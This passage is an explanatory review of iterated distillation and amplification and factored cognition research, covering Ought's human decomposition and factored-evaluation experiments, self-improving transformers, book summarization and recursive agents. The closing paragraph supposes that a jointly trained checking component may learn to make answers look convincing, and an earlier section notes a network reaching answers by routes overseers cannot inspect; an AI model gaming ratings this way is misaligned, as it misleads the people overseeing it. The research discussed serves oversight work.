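In his Farlamp project, which Christiano funded, Richard Möhn studied what happens when the training answers contain mistakes. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he asks when failures by the overseer, the amplified system that supplies the training answers, make the whole process more or less reliable. He used code that he and Saunders had adapted from the 2018 IDA experiments, and deliberately made the overseer fail some of the time.

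In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (February 2020), Möhn reported that a very small model learned to be more reliable than its overseer. This is plausible if the overseer's mistakes are random, because a network tends to learn the pattern in its training answers, and random mistakes have no pattern. The network would probably still learn a systematic mistake, such as one caused by always splitting a certain type of question badly.

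Möhn found the result encouraging but said that such a small experiment yielded few insights, and that his own errors had made some of the other results useless. He had planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, but that part was still at an early stage when the project ended soon afterwards. He explained in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) that his funding from Christiano ran until January 2020, two other funds turned him down, and he left the field that March.

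*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) came closer to the full IDA cycle. The model solves addition problems by writing out its reasoning, is trained to give the same answers directly, and then moves on to longer numbers. Like Evans and colleagues, Zhang and Parkes compare their method to AlphaZero, with written reasoning in place of the tree search. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* that the method took a model from 6-digit examples to 24-digit addition.

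Lee and colleagues trained a Transformer with 14 million parameters using a simpler method that doesn't break problems into sub-questions. The model trained on correct answers to easy problems, attempted slightly harder ones, added its own answers to the training data and repeated the process. It progressed from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers, with the digits written in reverse order, without any check on its answers.

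Errors did much more damage in multiplication, even though the model wrote out its steps. The model started from correct examples with numbers of up to five digits, and after seven rounds it got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit products right. Wrong answers had entered the training data and made the next round's answers worse.

Lee and colleagues solved the problem with two filters that didn't require knowing the correct answers. They threw out answers much shorter than the others, since wrong answers often skipped steps. They also trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, single models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. With both filters, accuracy was nearly perfect up to nine digits by round 31. In a maze task, models trained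 with voting progressed from paths of 9 moves to paths of 30, while training without it collapsed.

IDA could use the same kind of vote to filter amplified answers before distillation, but the vote would only catch mistakes that the models don't share. Five models that learned from the same poor human decompositions might well agree on the wrong answer.

### Why decompose if the tree is discarded?

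One objection to IDA is that distillation discards the intermediate steps. The network trains only on questions and final answers, so a training example looks the same whether the answer came from a tree of tiny sub-tasks or from a few experts talking the question over. The experts would be quicker, so decomposition seems pointless.

That point is fair for questions experts can answer, but IDA is for questions they can't, where a tree of sub-tasks may be the only way to get a training answer. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes the fundamental problem as reducing long tasks to short ones that make sense on their own, because people can then demonstrate the short tasks and give feedback on them.

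Distillation replaces whole branches of the decomposition tree with a single model call. Replacing people one step at a time wouldn't be enough, because if a tree has a million steps and a model takes over 90% of them, people would have 100,000 left to do. The model can still decompose questions, so it can fall back on the slow process or use it to check a fast answer.

The objection is stronger as a point about safety. Part of the appeal of decomposition is that people can inspect and approve each step, but a network trained on final answers may reach them in some other way. Bai and colleagues give a small example. Their network with the running-sum target formed a tree similar to the one in the network trained by gradual removal, but it also had a component that looked at all the relevant digits at once. Both networks were almost always right, so people could not detect this difference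 from the answers alone. Comparing fast and slow answers can expose mistakes, but people would need other methods to find out how the network reached its answers.

### Choosing between a fast and a slow answer

Project 3 was about when a trained model should split a question instead of answering it in one call. Evans and colleagues noted that many machine learning systems had to respond in a fraction of a second. They expected more systems to have time to think as people applied them to mathematics, science and business strategy.

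"Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification" starts with a simple version, in which the fast process always runs and makes one call to the network. The system then decides whether to run the slow process, which makes at most n calls to the same network, given a stated penalty for computation. It could learn this decision end to end by running both processes during training and seeing when the extra calls improved the answer enough to justify the computation. Alternatively, it could rely on the fast process's confidence, provided that this is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

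Suppose, for illustration, that the fast process uses 1 unit of compute per question and is right 80% of the time, while the slow one uses 20 units and is right 95% of the time. If the system runs the slow process only on the 30% of questions where the fast one is least confident, it uses an average of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units per question, compared with 20 for running the slow process on every question.

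Out of 100 questions, the fast process gets 20 wrong. If 18 of those are among the 30 least confident cases, only 2 errors remain in the other 70. If the slow process answers the 30 instead and gets an average of 4.5 wrong, the average total is 6.5 errors, for an accuracy of 93.5%.

| Strategy | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast process only | 1 | 80% |
| Slow process only | 20 | 95% |
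| Slow process on the 30% least confident cases | 7 | 93.5% |
| Slow process on a random 30% of cases | 7 | 84.5% |

The last two strategies use the same amount of compute, so the nine-point difference comes entirely from how they choose which answers to doubt. To pick the worst 30%, the system only has to rank its answers correctly. Its confidence scores also need to be calibrated if it decides about each question separately, using a fixed threshold. If every score were ten points too high, the ranking would still be correct, but too few answers would fall below the threshold.

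Evans and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues, who found that modern image-recognition networks were poorly calibrated by default but that adjusting a single number corrected most of the problem. Calibration is harder in IDA because each round moves on to more difficult questions than the last. A correction that works on questions the model has already mastered may not work on the next round's questions, where good calibration matters most.

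Adaptive computation could also save compute during training, since the distilled model doesn't need to be amplified on classes of questions it already answers perfectly. At test time, the system might receive a batch of questions with a single compute budget, and have to decide which questions to break down first and how far to break them down.

Deciding how much computation to use on each question may not need a sophisticated method. AlphaZero spent a fixed share of its remaining match time on each move, whatever the position. In the earlier research that Evans and colleagues review, Universal Transformers did better on some language tasks with adaptive computation, but Fojo and colleagues found that ordinary recurrent networks could do about as well with a fixed number of steps. Evans and colleagues therefore wanted to compare any adaptive method with fixed computation and with simple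 rules for using more computation on harder questions.

Leading models in 2026 have effort settings that let a user or developer choose how much computation goes into an answer. Project 3 would have the system choose for each question, based on the model's uncertainty. A model that guesses confidently would seldom trigger the slow process, and leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer.

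## Whether thinking can be split into small separate pieces

People can split many mathematics problems by following the rules of algebra. No such rules exist for a question like which policies would curb climate change, but IDA needs people to split such questions too. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can do this by repeatedly breaking a question into self-contained pieces. Stuhlmüller has said that factored cognition is a research question and not an approach to AI alignment on its own. Even if the hypothesis is true, researchers still need a method such as IDA to turn the pieces into a well-behaved model.

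Each piece has to be self-contained, so if the overall task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem should be able to do one piece of it, perhaps without knowing that it involves physics. This is harder than ordinary teamwork, where everyone knows the goal. On crowdsourcing sites such as Mechanical Turk, the organiser usually decides in advance how to divide the work, while in factored cognition the workers have to divide it themselves. Wikipedia's editors organise their own work, but they know what they are writing and can spend years learning about the subject.

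### Fifteen minutes per person

Stuhlmüller set out Ought's version of the idea in a talk he gave several times in spring 2018. Each person gets a question and a short time, for example 15 minutes. They can answer it or send sub-questions to other people, who see only the sub-question and work under the same limits. People pass long texts as pointers, references that the recipient can open, so a question about a character in a novel doesn't have to contain the novel.

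The time limit is for safety and training. Nobody works long enough to build an understanding that exists only in their head, so the record shows everything that passes from one step to the next. People can check those steps, and a model can learn to imitate them.

Stuhlmüller pointed out that such a system can carry out any algorithm, given enough people. If it fails on some problem, it must be because people with a few minutes each can't work out which algorithm to use.

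Stuhlmüller's hardest example was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A normal reader has solved many simpler problems by then, and has built up concepts and a sense of what to try. Someone with 15 minutes has none of this and no time to acquire it. Stuhlmüller wasn't sure how to replace that learning. He suggested that people could start by translating the relevant parts of the book into detailed statements of what each term and proposition means, so that others could later ask whether one proposition implies another. He acknowledged that this resembles early AI research that tried to write knowledge down as explicit rules. He thought Ought's main advantage was that it could accept procedures that take a huge amount of work, since distillation would later make it unnecessary to run them in full.

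Ought tested the idea on people because the language models of 2018 and 2019 couldn't do open-ended reasoning. If people couldn't solve problems this way, training a model to imitate them would be of little use.

### Reading questions and programming puzzles

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, a web app that arranges questions and sub-questions in a tree. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

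A question that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when the group factored it, so the group finished only a few. Ought believed the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice. It also suspected that the 90-second limits made people frantic, and planned instead to limit how much they could read and write. Stuhlmüller's tentative conclusion was that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard."

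Over the same months, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought called Relay. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require code. Each person had ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

The longest chain passed through 41 people and failed, probably because of a bug in a single line of code. Ten minutes was too short for anyone to understand the program well enough to find the bug. Relay went better when one player left the next player a small, clear job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

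Ought did not rigorously compare Relay with working alone, so these numbers can't establish how much worse Relay was. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent about 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem on average, but the time was spread very unevenly. Some volunteers also couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. Relay was also a loose test of factored cognition, since every player could see the original problem and all the earlier notes.

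### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation, in which participants broke down a task in order to do it, to factored evaluation, in which they broke down the job of deciding which of two finished answers was better.

Ought switched from using decomposition to generate answers to using it to check them, for several reasons. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their work through decomposition. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Generating answers this way had required enormous trees of subquestions for any interesting task, and Ought had started to let well-informed participants answer the less interesting branches directly.

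The last reason was that a demonstration shows a model what to do, but doesn't specify how bad each departure from it is. A judgment that one answer is better than another can serve directly as a reward in training, which in IDA meant distilling by reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question such as what a critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. The answers came from two experts who had read all of it, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six further questions. Each received another pair of answers, one honest and one malicious, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations.

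Ought hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people played. Instead, players found tricks that suited album reviews and the rules of the game. The trees also grew very large again, and in one extreme case 22 participants completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, and had its own staff design the strategies. By autumn 2019, Ought had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably.

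### One step of an argument at a time

In January 2020, Ought published a more controlled study by a team that included Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations to rebut it.

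At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had intermediate claims, each with its own quotations, and each judge saw only one step. One judge might assess whether two quotations supported an intermediate claim, while another assessed whether the intermediate claims, if true, supported the main one.

At least four people estimated the probability that each step was valid. Ought combined their estimates and accepted the main claim only if every step passed a threshold. The analysis covered 49 argument trees and 2,722 judgments.

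| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 0.69 |

The first two rows total 51 trees, but Ought said it had restricted the analysis to 49, so the rows don't cover exactly the same claims.

The bigger problem is that Ought chose the threshold and the way of combining judgments after seeing the data. It chose them separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false ones rare among those accepted. At depth 0, where the judges knew nothing about the review, the rule still had an accuracy of 0.55, slightly above the 0.51 it would have had by rejecting everything. Three other settings at depth 2 gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text. The study therefore provides some evidence that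 judges with little context can spot bad arguments, but almost none that depth 2 beats depth 1.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", but the critic was describing immature adults. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the whole review. Ought describes such cases as

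P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The quotation makes the claim look likely, although the full review makes it very unlikely. The second expert could answer only with a quotation of about 200 characters, while the evidence against the claim might be scattered over 5,000. Ought proposed larger trees and rebuttals that could contain their own claims, but had not tested either.

Evans linked to the study in a 2020 forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In the comments, a reader, Wei Dai, asked whether the study was Ought's final word, since the results seemed inconclusive and he could find nothing newer. Ought explained its change of direction in 2022. It said that when an experiment failed, it had been hard to tell whether decomposition was at fault or the researchers had picked an unsuitable task. It also said the findings "seemed brittle" and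 unlikely to hold in real use.

### Were the experiments a fair test?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that anyone who had worked at a company should have expected these failures. He presented the argument as a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions. He wrote that companies stand to gain a lot from dividing work well but still do it badly because coordination is difficult and scarce. For example, a lawyer knows contract law and a business owner knows what the contract is for, but an owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually end up with a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together.

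Wentworth took Relay as confirmation of his doubts about splitting up thinking. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that progress came when someone ignored them and solved the whole problem. He also thought a very large tree would favour persuasive answers over correct ones, even if everyone in it was honest, because people pass on what convinces them. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and was more hopeful about mathematics. But a method for aligning AI has to work on nearly every problem, and one sub-problem that people can't split could ruin the result.

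Stuhlmüller replied that an intentionally one-sided rant leaves other people to correct its mistakes. Others argued at more length that small groups of untrained people were never a fair test. Relay's players were mostly strangers with little practice, and Ought concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient. Others also argued that copies of a single model, unlike employees, could share a goal, and that developers could train the model once in an elaborate way of working together, whereas a company has to teach every new employee. Wentworth accepted the point about training.

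The defenders also pointed out that if each question has two sub-questions, 100 rounds of IDA approximate a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, far more than any human organisation has. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow. Neither side had evidence about trees of that size.

The defence works well for Relay and the seven Mosaic sessions, which Ought ran mainly to improve its methods, but it is weaker for factored evaluation. *Progress Update October 2019* (2019) reports that more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments. The later film study used arguments of at most a few steps about one-page reviews, and the judges still disagreed widely. People find it hard to reason with so little context, though well-trained models might do better.

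### Summarizing books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a large-scale version in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize novels far too long for it to read at once. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarized the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. It was trained on example summaries that people wrote and on their comparisons of its attempts. People judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

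Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020. On a seven-point scale, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, and human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because mistakes accumulated from one step to the next.

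Some mistakes came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking for a dance. A better decomposition could fix this by letting the model query the surrounding pages. A fix is harder to see when a novel builds up resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary. The film reviews posed the same difficulty, because the evidence was spread so thinly that no single piece contained enough of it.

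The experiment used only part of IDA. The splitting procedure was fixed, so the model didn't learn to decompose tasks. Each call also received earlier summaries as context. Wu and colleagues didn't distil the process into a model that summarizes a book in one call. That would have required a model able to read a whole book, and would have saved little computation, because most of the computation went into summarizing the original sections.

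### From experiments with people to Elicit

By 2022, language models could do some of the work that Ought had once given to people. Ought was then building Elicit, an assistant for finding and analysing research papers, which Stuhlmüller described as a natural continuation of the human experiments. To decide whether a study was double-blind, for example, Ought would ask whether the participants knew who was getting the treatment, and whether the researchers knew. To answer the question about participants, it would ask whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentions one.

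*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought developed these breakdowns. A developer writes a simple breakdown as a program that calls a language model, and runs it on papers for which the correct answers are known. The developer then looks through the record of every call to find the step that failed, and improves that step or splits it further.

The baseline was Elicit's existing method, which picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. On papers held back for testing, the system's accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from the baseline's 25% to 65%, though the test had only 20 cases. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on how well patients stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

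Much of the gain came from reading more of the paper. For the simpler question of whether a trial used a placebo, Ought built a careful breakdown that imitated its own reasoning about the groups in each trial, and also asked the model about every paragraph separately. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, almost entirely because of the paragraph-by-paragraph check. A short program that searched for words like "placebo" scored 94% on this question but only 10% on describing the placebo, where the full breakdown was much more useful.

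These results show that breaking up a task can make a weak model more useful and its mistakes easier to find. They provide less evidence about the hypothesis, because the developers designed the breakdowns, understood the whole task and had the correct answers to check against.

Elicit is now a commercial product that, according to the company, searches more than 138 million papers and is trusted by over five million researchers. In a May 2026 evaluation on 994 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, the company reported that Elicit found 95% of the relevant studies and extracted data with 96% accuracy. A systematic review already has standard stages, such as searching, screening and extracting data, so nobody has to work out how to divide it.

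### Recursive calls in current models

Current models can choose their own way of dividing a task. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model inspects parts of a long text and calls itself on pieces it selects, instead of reading the text directly. Its first choice of how to split the task had an important effect on the result, though it often recovered from a bad choice. Giving the model examples of good splits greatly improved its performance. A small model also improved after training on successful runs from a much larger one, which gives some support to IDA's plan to teach decomposition by demonstration.

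*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for decomposition. It uses reinforcement learning to train agents to delegate to copies of themselves. The trained agents handled tasks too long for the underlying model to read at once. They also solved much harder tasks than those in training, delegating up to ten levels deep, and finished up to 2.5 times as fast when copies could work in parallel. However, Tran and Kiela found that a single chain of reasoning usually matched or beat divided work when both had the same budget.

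Many of these systems drop the strict isolation that Ought required. The prompt for each sub-task in *Select-Then-Decompose* includes the original question and earlier results. *ReCAP* (2025) goes further by showing the model the higher-level plan again after each sub-task and letting it revise what remains. This should help with mistakes like the misread marriage proposal, but the steps are no longer self-contained, so a person checking one would have to understand much more of the task.

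Isolating sub-problems can also help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues that a model which sees an entire chain of reasoning can learn shortcuts that work only on problems like those in training. A model that sees only a fresh sub-problem can't use those shortcuts, so it does better on unfamiliar problems. On familiar problems, seeing the whole chain does little harm.

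How developers train the system matters as much as what each call can see. *Recursive Agent Optimization* trains the agents end to end, so they learn to delegate in whatever way earns reward. Ought wanted to avoid this kind of joint training. If developers train all the parts together to produce answers that people rate highly, a part meant to check evidence may learn to produce whatever makes the answer look convincing.
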